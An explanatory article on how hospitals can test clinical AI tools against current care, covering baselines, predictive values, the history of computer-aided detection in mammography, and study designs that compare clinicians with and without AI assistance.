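# Testing clinical AI against current care: baselines, whole-workflow comparisons and how performance can fall

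## Why a tool's accuracy does not tell a hospital whether care improves

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) tools help health professionals diagnose disease, predict what will happen to a patient or choose a treatment. Some mark suspicious areas on scans. Others monitor electronic health records and send an alert when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software when it counts as a medical device, had cleared more than 1,200 tools, most for medical imaging. About 90% of US health systems had adopted some kind of imaging AI, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA.

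A hospital considering buying a clinical AI tool needs to know whether its patients will be better off with the tool in the workflow than they are today. The evidence is usually an accuracy figure from past cases. Accuracy matters because a tool that cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones will not help anyone. But the figure leaves out who reads the output, what they do next and how good care already was.

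### The tool, the clinician and the path to treatment

A developer can test a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by running it on a thousand old X-rays and counting its hits and misses. This measures the tool's standalone performance, which is how well it does with no clinician involved. Researchers can also give the same X-rays to unassisted clinicians, in this case radiologists who have their usual resources, such as earlier images and the patient's notes, but do not see the tool's output. In a third test, researchers give radiologists both the X-rays and the output, and score their decisions.

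A tool's accuracy can be measured on stored X-rays, years after the patients went home. In daily care, an X-ray waits in a queue until a radiologist opens it and writes a report. A doctor, who may be busy elsewhere, then has to read the report and put in a chest drain if the patient needs one. The AI-assisted workflow is this whole process with the tool in it, including how staff use, ignore or act on its output. To find out whether the tool improves care, a hospital needs to compare this workflow with its status quo baseline, which is the measured accuracy, speed and outcomes of current care, with all the existing checks.

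Separate scores for a tool and a clinician do not predict how well the two will do together. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, a June 2026 article, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues compared clinicians alone, clinicians with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the model alone. The model alone outperformed the clinicians, yet clinicians who had its help reasoned no better than those without it. In a later trial, Everett and colleagues trained the clinicians and specified whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view, and diagnostic accuracy improved markedly.

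Angus and colleagues treat the software, its interface and the training staff receive as a single intervention to be tested. They expect the same sepsis alert to work differently in an emergency department than on a ward, or in a community hospital than in a teaching hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, points out that a model can stay accurate on patients from other hospitals and still not improve care, because its predictions come too late or repeat what clinicians already know. It adds that a model that ranks patients only slightly better than its predecessor may be worth having if it reliably identifies when treatment should change.

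Few studies of clinical AI examine workflow. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 publications and found workflow or process measures in 13 (4.7%). Their filters favoured prospective studies, real deployments, reviews and economic evaluations, so the share in the wider literature may well be lower. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg complained of the same gap in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. They argue, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, that research funding may favour novelty and performance metrics over rigorous study of clinical impact.

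Evidence that a tool improves care is often missing, partly because collecting data on patients' outcomes can cost more than building the tool did, as Angus and colleagues point out. Developers can often obtain FDA clearance without showing that patients do better, which leaves much of the testing to hospitals. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

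### What the accuracy figures mean

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the best available determination of a patient's true condition. In screening mammography, the routine breast X-ray of women with no known disease, researchers commonly count a woman as having had cancer if a registry records a diagnosis within a year of screening. This rule is sensible, but it means that a woman whose tumour is diagnosed after fourteen months counts as cancer-free, even if the tumour was visible on the image.

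Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a tool or clinician correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom they correctly leave unflagged. Both measures start from patients whose true condition is already known. A doctor who sees an alert doesn't yet know whether the patient has the disease, so the more relevant measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have it. This value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease.

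Suppose a hospital runs a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, ten of whom have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tool finds nine of the ten sick patients. It also flags 99 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is 9 out of 108, about 8%, and eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The tool has no defect that would explain this. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nine tenths of a very small one. In general:

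positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same tool would raise 260 alarms and 180 of them would be right, a positive predictive value of 69%. If half the patients had it, the value would be 90%. Test sets for rare conditions are often made up of half diseased cases to save effort, so the value on a hospital's own wards would be much lower than on the test set.

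Screening mammography is even harder than the example in the table. At 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002, about 5.5 of every 1,000 screening mammograms were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists flagged 83.1% of those as abnormal and cleared 89.2% of the rest, but only 4.1% of the mammograms they flagged came from women with cancer.

The percentage of correct answers is a worse guide. The tool in the table is correct for 900 of every 1,000 patients. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 990 but would find no disease.

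Many tools produce a score, and the hospital picks the threshold above which staff act. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across those thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the calculation does not include prevalence, a hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms a ward will have to deal with.

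### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Long before the current wave of AI, breast radiologists found that an accurate tool does not necessarily improve care. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer. In June 1998 the FDA approved the first such system, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker. The radiologist was meant to read the mammogram as usual, then switch on the software and re-examine the areas it had marked.

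The FDA (1998) reported that the device raised detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The agency estimated that, of the 20 cancers radiologists missed without the device, about half looked benign and half went unnoticed. A gain of nearly eight therefore required radiologists to accept the device's correct marks on most of the ten cancers they had overlooked, or on some they had judged benign.

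In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) to read less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

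An early study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday practice used records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities. Seven facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, so researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and with results from the 36 that never adopted it. After adoption, radiologists called more women back for further tests, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 cancers occurred among women whose mammograms were read with CAD, too few to distinguish the rise from chance. The cancer detection rate hardly changed. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists, accuracy measured by AUC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

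Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that stays within the milk ducts and is less aggressive than invasive cancer, also grew from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, which might itself be ductal carcinoma in situ.

Facilities chose whether to adopt CAD, so some other change could explain these results. The adopters' recall rates had started unusually low, so some drift back towards the average would have been natural, but drift alone would not explain why they rose well above the rate at facilities that never used CAD. A more serious doubt was that most of the images were on film and the radiologists were still new to the software.

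Lehman and colleagues dealt with both problems. They studied 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four in five of the mammograms. The researchers obtained the diagnoses from linked cancer registries. The table compares their results with those from the seven earlier adopters.

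| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

By the later period, the sharp rise in recalls and any sign of better sensitivity had both disappeared. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

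One of the later findings points to harm. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. In an earlier reader study, radiologists were more likely to pass over certain visible tumours when the software had not marked them, which could explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues rightly urge caution about this subgroup result. The radiologists did only about 12% of their reading without CAD, and the women screened with and without it may have differed in ways the data do not record. The evidence that CAD brought no benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it made radiologists miss cancers.

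Low prevalence explains much of the disappointment. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic view, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. For every 1,000 women, the software would reveal one cancer that the radiologist had missed and place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist has to act on that one mark and dismiss nearly all the others. Laboratory studies had shown that the software could mark cancers on selected images, which is a far easier task.

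The value of computer-aided detection (CAD) also depended on what it replaced. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it. This was the right comparison for a screening programme that already used two readers, but it gave little evidence about whether CAD would improve care at a clinic where one radiologist read each mammogram.

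Later systems and workflows did better. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review from January 2026, cites real-world screening data in which AI-assisted reading found 17.6% more cancers without increasing recalls. AI-supported reading also found more cancers in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. CAD's record therefore does not predict how current tools will perform. But US insurers had been paying for CAD for more than a decade before a study of this size showed that it did not improve detection.

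### How a good tool can fail to help

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, an article from August 2026, blames bad implementation for many more failures than weak models. Some of these failures merely waste money. Others cause whole-system degradation, a fall in the accuracy, speed or outcomes of care after a tool arrives, even though the tool is accurate alone. An accurate tool can go wrong in at least these ways:

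- It moves some patients up a queue, and the patients behind them wait longer.
- It finds more people who need a scan, a bed or a specialist than the hospital can serve.
- Staff ignore the output, or see it too late to act.
- Clinicians accept wrong advice with too little scrutiny, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that was right.
- After months with the tool, clinicians become worse at the task without it, which is called deskilling.
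- The hospital drops an older safeguard, such as a second reader, and errors that it used to catch now reach patients.

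## Measuring how accurate and how fast care is now

A hospital usually knows how many chest X-rays it takes in a year, but not how many collapsed lungs its doctors miss. It has to count those misses before a new tool arrives, because once staff have seen the tool's output, it can't find out what they would have decided without it.

In 2019, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto measured how accurately its doctors and nurses predicted which of their own general medicine patients would die or need intensive care. The hospital was developing a model to predict the same outcomes, and *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's predictions with the clinicians'. The paper cites a review of 24 studies of similar models, none of which had made that comparison.

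### Building the baseline

The first step is to choose which decision to measure, and for which patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that "predicts deterioration" is too vague a purpose for a tool unless someone can say what should happen next, such as a bedside reassessment or a transfer. A baseline needs to be equally specific. The Toronto researchers asked clinicians to review every patient on their list and name those likely to die or need intensive care at any point in the stay. Because the question covered the whole list, the answers also covered patients nobody was worried about. Clinicians may still have interpreted "likely" differently from one another, and the researchers suggest asking for a probability instead.

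The hospital then lists the checks that already catch mistakes. Suppose a trainee radiologist reading overnight scans spots 85 of every 100 fractures. A senior colleague who re-reads the scans in the morning finds ten of the other 15, and the hospital calls those patients back. The hospital's current sensitivity is therefore 95%, with a delay of some hours for ten patients. A tool that finds 90 fractures would be more sensitive than the trainee alone but less sensitive than the hospital's current process. A baseline that excludes AI may no longer describe current care. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* cites a study in which two-thirds of hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, were using it in their clinical work.

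The Toronto team used death in hospital or transfer to intensive care as the reference standard, because both are easy to find in the records. But doctors decide who goes to intensive care, and their criteria vary between hospitals. If a nurse correctly sees that a patient on the ward is getting worse and the team successfully treats the patient there, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

Cases should be consecutive or randomly chosen, because staff tend to remember the dramatic ones. In Toronto, a research assistant visited the ward once each weekday and collected 3,374 predictions covering 960 hospital stays. They came from 23 attending physicians (senior doctors in charge), 20 residents (doctors in training) and 129 nurses. This baseline leaves out nights and weekends, when fewer staff may be on duty and an alert might help most.

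The clinicians flagged about a third of the patients who went on to die or need intensive care, and about a third of their flags were right. The analysis used one randomly chosen prediction per stay. In practice, a patient's nurse, resident and attending physician can each raise the alarm, so the ward as a whole may have noticed more of these patients.

The model had a higher AUC than the clinicians (0.77 against 0.64), but the two had nearly the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (0.32 and 0.33). The clinicians had answered yes or no, which gives a single point on the receiver operating characteristic curve, while the model's graded score gives the whole curve. That difference alone tends to favour the model on AUC.

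An average can also hide large differences between clinicians. Residents and attending physicians had higher F1 scores (0.38 and 0.37) than nurses (0.27), though Verma and colleagues had not designed the study to compare them. The spread was wider in *Nephrology providers' perspective and use of mortality prognostic tools in dialysis patients*, where staff in Vermont said whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set period. Their average accuracy was 68%, but individuals ranged from 47% to 91%. A tool that matched the average would be less accurate than the best of them. A baseline should therefore show results by clinician, shift and site. It should also give the number of cases behind each result, because a doctor with 20 cases can score poorly by chance.

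### Finding out who was really ill

If an emergency department misses a heart attack and sends the patient home, the patient may later go to a different hospital, and the first hospital's records will show a correct discharge. Counting everyone who does not come back as healthy therefore makes current care look better than it is. Following patients for longer reveals more of the missed cases, but it also picks up disease that began after the visit.

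Verification bias is harder to spot. It arises when clinicians' own judgement determines who gets the definitive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and clinicians flag 80 of those 100 along with 90 healthy patients. Every flagged patient has a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others does.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all had a biopsy | 80 | 90 |
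| Not flagged, had a biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

The true sensitivity is 80% and the true specificity 90%. An analyst who counts only the patients with a biopsy result will report a sensitivity of 98% (80 out of 82) and a specificity of 47% (81 out of 171). If the hospital picked the unflagged patients for biopsy at random, the analyst can count each of them ten times and recover the true figures. This correction fails if doctors picked the patients who worried them most. A hospital also can't biopsy healthy people just to measure its own accuracy, so more often it will ask a second expert to re-read a random sample of scans that the first reader called normal, or follow the patients for a year.

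But experts disagree with one another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Although they used the same guidelines and transcripts, their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist supplied the reference standard. The article recommends having several clinicians rate the same cases without seeing the AI's rating or one another's, and deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements.

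The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two radiologists who each call 95% of scans normal would agree on 90.5% of them even if they assigned the labels at random. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.16. A third reader can settle disagreements that have a right answer, such as whether a discharge note included an emergency instruction. When a disagreement reflects a real range of opinion, reporting the range is more honest than forcing a consensus.

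Routine quality measures avoid part of this problem. In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women whom radiologists call back for more tests. It does not measure whether they called back the right women, so it should be reported with the cancer detection rate. The US radiologists who worked without computer-aided detection between 2003 and 2009 made about 22 recalls for each cancer they found.

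In colonoscopy, the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, but doctors who examine similar patients should find them about equally often, so a lower rate than a colleague's suggests that a doctor is overlooking some. However, a doctor who finds one adenoma and then stops looking carefully scores as well as one who finds five. Still, many hospitals already collect these rates for each clinician over years, which few special studies can do.

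### How many patients a baseline needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, and in screening there are very few of them. The number needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If a screening service expects its radiologists to catch about 80% of cancers and wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points, it needs a sample of about 246 women with cancer (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025). If 0.6% of the women screened have cancer, that means 41,000 mammograms, which would take a clinic that does 10,000 a year about four years.

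| Share of patients with the disease | Tests needed for ±5 points | Tests needed for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,230 | 310 |
| 5% | 4,920 | 1,240 |
| 0.6% | 41,000 | about 10,300 |

These numbers are minimums. A hospital that wants a separate figure for each of three sites needs this many tests at each. A hospital also needs more tests if a few clinicians read most of the cases, because one doctor's mistakes tend to be similar. The Toronto team planned for 948 admissions, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in sensitivity between clinicians and the model. They recorded only 61 deaths or transfers, so the finding that clinicians flagged about a third of these patients has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

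Collecting known cancers and checking how many the radiologists reported saves effort but reintroduces verification bias, because the collection mostly leaves out cancers that nobody found. Specificity is much easier to estimate, because more than 40,000 of the 41,000 mammograms are from women without cancer.

### How long patients wait

Turnaround time covers only the wait from X-ray to report. Software can shorten that wait without the patient getting a chest drain any sooner, so the baseline should also record the waits for the X-ray, the doctor's decision and the drain, and the total wait. LungIMPACT, a British trial of AI that prioritised chest X-rays, measured waits beyond the report, to a CT scan and to a diagnosis.

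Hospital records often don't distinguish between when staff collected a sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that researchers separate these times and preserve the record as it stood at each one. If a laboratory corrects a morning result in the afternoon but the database stores the correction under the morning's time, an analyst could wrongly conclude that doctors ignored a warning they hadn't yet received.

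Most reports of waiting times give the median, the wait of the patient in the middle. Suppose nine of ten patients get a chest drain within 40 minutes and the tenth waits six hours. The tenth patient is in the most danger, but the median would be the same if that patient had waited one hour. Delays in resolving alarms on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, are similarly uneven. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about three-quarters of alarms took a minute or less to resolve, while 8% took more than four minutes. A hospital should therefore also report the 90th or 95th percentile, and the share of patients who waited longer than is safe. It needs to follow each patient from start to finish, because the medians of the separate intervals do not add up to the median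 total wait.

Some patients die before treatment or never receive it, so they have no time to treatment. Leaving them out makes care look faster than it was. Reporting the share of all patients treated within an hour includes them. This group can be large: when Pulick and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict deterioration, a sizeable fraction of patients were still untreated when their risk scores rose. The researchers see this as an opportunity to treat patients sooner, but a baseline also has to establish how many of the untreated patients needed treatment at that point.

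### What "AI beats doctors" studies measure

Published studies can be a poor substitute for a hospital's own baseline measurements because the doctors in them are often not doing their normal work. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

One of the better studies, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), tested OpenAI's o1 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Five of its six experiments used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who could not tell which lists came from AI, scored them.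 The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. Differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51), so the reference standard depends considerably on the grader's judgment.

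At triage, the physicians in the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) had the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note and a few other details. Later they also had test results and the treating doctors' notes, which included their reasoning. They never met the patients. Both physicians specialised in internal medicine, and every patient in the sample had been ill enough for the hospital to admit.

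Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that the study had tested no emergency physicians. She also argued that an emergency doctor doing triage first wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them, and that guessing the final diagnosis isn't the point. The doctor will list a heart attack ahead of heartburn even when heartburn is more likely. She would rather know how often the AI misses deadly conditions.

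In one of their written-case experiments, Brodeur and colleagues found that the model listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents. The result is not conclusive because the experiment used only 18 cases, but it suggests that the model's lead depends on what researchers choose to count.

The study did not score the emergency team, which is a bigger gap for a hospital because the team had examined the patients and its decisions were the status quo. The sample also left out everyone the department sent home, for whom a missed diagnosis can be especially dangerous. Wei Xing, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, said the paper does not show which patients the model gets wrong, so its errors might cluster among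 older people or those with unusual symptoms.

The authors largely agree about the limits. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, note that emergency decisions often depend on triage and immediate treatment rather than diagnostic accuracy, and ask for prospective trials. Peter Brodeur told the trade publication DHI, in *AI vs. physicians* (2026), that the next step is to test whether physicians make better decisions with these models than with conventional resources.

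Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors, produced an even larger gap. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a physician or AI system asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. MAI-DxO reached 85.5% accuracy at its most thorough setting. Twenty-one physicians, who worked on the 56 most recent cases, averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

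Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and every other online source of medical information, because the published cases were online and a search could have turned up the answers. But a family doctor facing a baffling illness would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, so 19.9% is a poor status quo baseline. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison.

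None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a benign condition, so the study could not measure false alarms either. A system that suggests rare diseases too readily would do well on these cases but might send many healthy people for unnecessary tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what researchers should report about a human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Hospitals could ask for the same details from any vendor that says its product outperforms doctors.

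### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest way to use a baseline is to measure care before and after introducing the tool, but outcomes can change for other reasons. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, 8.0% of general medicine stays from 2011 to late 2018 involved a death or a transfer to intensive care. The rate was 7.1% over the following winter and early spring, and 6.4% in the study period from the end of April to August 2019. It fell even though the hospital had no early warning system running. If the hospital had switched on an ineffective system at the end of April, a comparison with the 2011–2018 rate would have made it look as if the alerts had cut bad outcomes by a fifth.

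Chance may explain part of that fall, as the last period had only 61 such outcomes. Seasons matter too, because winter brings more flu and pneumonia. Over several years treatments improve, hospitals change their admission policies, and wards gain or lose experienced nurses. A hospital may also buy a tool after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Staff also tend to take more care when they know that someone is timing them or checking their decisions, so an observed trial period can look better than an unobserved baseline even if the tool does nothing. Collecting the data in the same way throughout, preferably from routine records, reduces that problem.

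A concurrent control deals with much of the rest. This is a group of similar patients whom the hospital treats over the same months without the tool. Analysts often use it in a difference-in-differences calculation:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

St. Michael's later introduced an early warning system called CHARTwatch on its general medicine ward. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths afterwards. In absolute terms, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, according to *equity signals from a deployed early warning model*. That drop is a before-and-after comparison, so if the rate on wards without alerts had dropped by 0.2 points over the same period, only 0.3 of the 0.5 points could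 be due to CHARTwatch. The researchers did include such wards, comparing 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 on specialist units that had no alerts, according to the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This may not hold, because specialist wards have different patients. A hospital should check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Staff who work on both kinds of ward can carry new habits from one to the other, which makes the tool's effect look smaller.

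A concurrent control can also reveal changes in the clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions during a visit and shows red for its most serious warnings. Over time, the clinicians with the tool made fewer of the common mistakes that trigger a red warning. Months of use had apparently improved their own work, so they could no longer serve as an unassisted baseline, even with the tool switched off. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that using AI can also make clinicians' own work worse.

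## Deciding what the AI-assisted workflow has to beat

The choice of comparison can determine whether a new tool is judged worthwhile, even before any cases are collected. A hospital that has measured its current care can use that as the baseline. But a tool that beats current care can still be a poor choice if the same money would have bought something better, or if the clinicians who check its output make the result less accurate.

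### Four possible comparisons

Take a hospital that wants a tool to help its radiologists find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

| AI-assisted workflow compared with | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|
| Current care, with all its checks | Whether patients would be better off than today |
| An unassisted clinician | Whether the output improves one clinician's decisions |
| The AI alone | Whether the clinician adds anything to the output |
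| A non-AI improvement at the same cost | Whether the tool is a good use of the money |

Published studies often treat current care and the unassisted clinician as the same thing, but they differ wherever a colleague re-reads the scans.

Hospitals easily overlook improvements that don't involve AI, because no vendor is selling them. Suppose an AI tool costs $150,000 a year and cuts the typical wait for a chest drain from 90 minutes to 70. If the same money paid for an extra evening radiologist who cut the wait to 60, the tool would beat current care, but the radiologist would help patients more. Few hospitals can test both options, but they can at least estimate the effect of the alternative. The tool's cost should include the staff time spent dismissing its false alarms.

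### Gains over the clinician and over the AI

Two engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a hospital should keep an AI-assisted workflow only if it beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. They score how well each case turns out under all three arrangements and take the average differences:

gain over the clinician = average of (assisted score − clinician's score)

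gain over the AI = average of (assisted score − AI's score)

Each gain has to exceed a threshold that the hospital sets in advance. If the threshold is zero, the workflow only has to be better. A hospital might set a higher threshold for the gain over the clinician, since the tool costs money. To allow for chance, Khosravi and Huo require the lower confidence bound of each gain, not just the estimate, to exceed its threshold. Running two tests usually makes a fluke more likely, but here the workflow has to pass both, so a fluke on one comparison isn't enough.

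They applied the rule to data from two published studies in which clinicians had judged the same cases with and without AI. The data cover 8,723 reads (a read is one clinician judging one case) in six settings, four from a chest X-ray study and two from a melanoma study. The clinician or model gives a probability *p* that the patient has the disease, and the score is 1 − (p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A doctor who says 80% scores 0.96 if the patient is ill and 0.36 if the patient is healthy. The table shows two of the six settings, with standard errors in brackets.

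| | Reads | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, with patient history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |

Assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones but lower than the model alone in all six settings, so no workflow passed. On balance, clinicians lowered their scores by departing from the model's predictions.

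By a one-sided test, the gain over the clinician is statistically clear in four of the six settings. The other two are chest X-ray settings in which the radiologists had the patient's history, which is closer to how they normally work. The shortfall against the model is clear in all six by the same test, though only narrowly in the melanoma row above. The gains also differ greatly in size. For a doctor looking at a real melanoma, a gain of 0.0836 is roughly equivalent to raising the stated probability from 60% to 72%. The chest X-ray gain in the table would raise it from 60% to 60.3%.

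These were reader studies, so they didn't test the model in deployment. The six settings come from only two studies and shouldn't be counted as six independent results. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once and may have remembered it. The scoring also rewards accurate probabilities, so a radiologist who says 70% and one who says 95% get different scores even though they might order the same scan. Part of the model's lead may therefore have no effect on what happens to patients.

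People and AI working together can also do better than either alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark in which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

### How to recover the missing comparisons

Once a tool is in use, the hospital sees only the assisted result. To find out what would have happened otherwise, it has to ask a clinician to read the case again without the AI, or score the AI's answer alone. In the chest X-ray data, an unaided read took 176 seconds, so rereading 10,000 cases would take radiologists almost 490 hours, while the model's answers would take them no extra time.

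Khosravi and Huo therefore propose a rule for choosing which cases to replay. The hospital first runs all three arrangements on a small pilot set. It then gives every later case two probabilities, one for a replay by a clinician and one for a replay by the AI. A probability goes up if the pilot shows that the missing result is hard to predict from what is known about the case, or if the comparison that uses the result is close to its threshold. It goes down if the replay is expensive, but never to zero. A replayed case that had a one-in-five chance of selection gets five times the weight in the correction, much as an analyst can count each biopsied patient ten times if one in ten was randomly chosen for biopsy.

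In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the rule led to the correct conclusion that the workflow beat both alternatives 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that ignores the distance to the threshold. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new rule did worse than the standard method (39.1% against 44.4%). For most hospitals, the exact formula probably matters less than choosing cases at random and recording the selection probabilities. If staff pick the cases that interest them, no later calculation can reliably correct the resulting bias.

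A replay shows what a clinician would have concluded from the scan, but not what would have happened to the patient. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug never finds out whether the patient would have recovered without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) deal with this by randomizing, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

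Suppose a hospital shows doctors the output for 1,000 patients and hides it for another 1,000.

| | Output shown | Output hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, became ill | 20 | 24 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 780 | 736 |
| Treated | 200 | 240 |

Doctors who saw the output missed four fewer patients. Nobody knows how many of the treated patients needed treatment, so the hospital can't count the unnecessary treatments in either group, but it can estimate the difference between the groups. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of patients in each would have stayed well without treatment. Doctors who saw the output left 44 more of those patients untreated, so they must have treated about 44 fewer people unnecessarily.

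The same method does not work for the AI alone. If the doctor treated a patient the AI would have left untreated, we can't observe what would have happened without treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only calculate a range for how the AI would compare, and that range is sometimes too wide to be useful.

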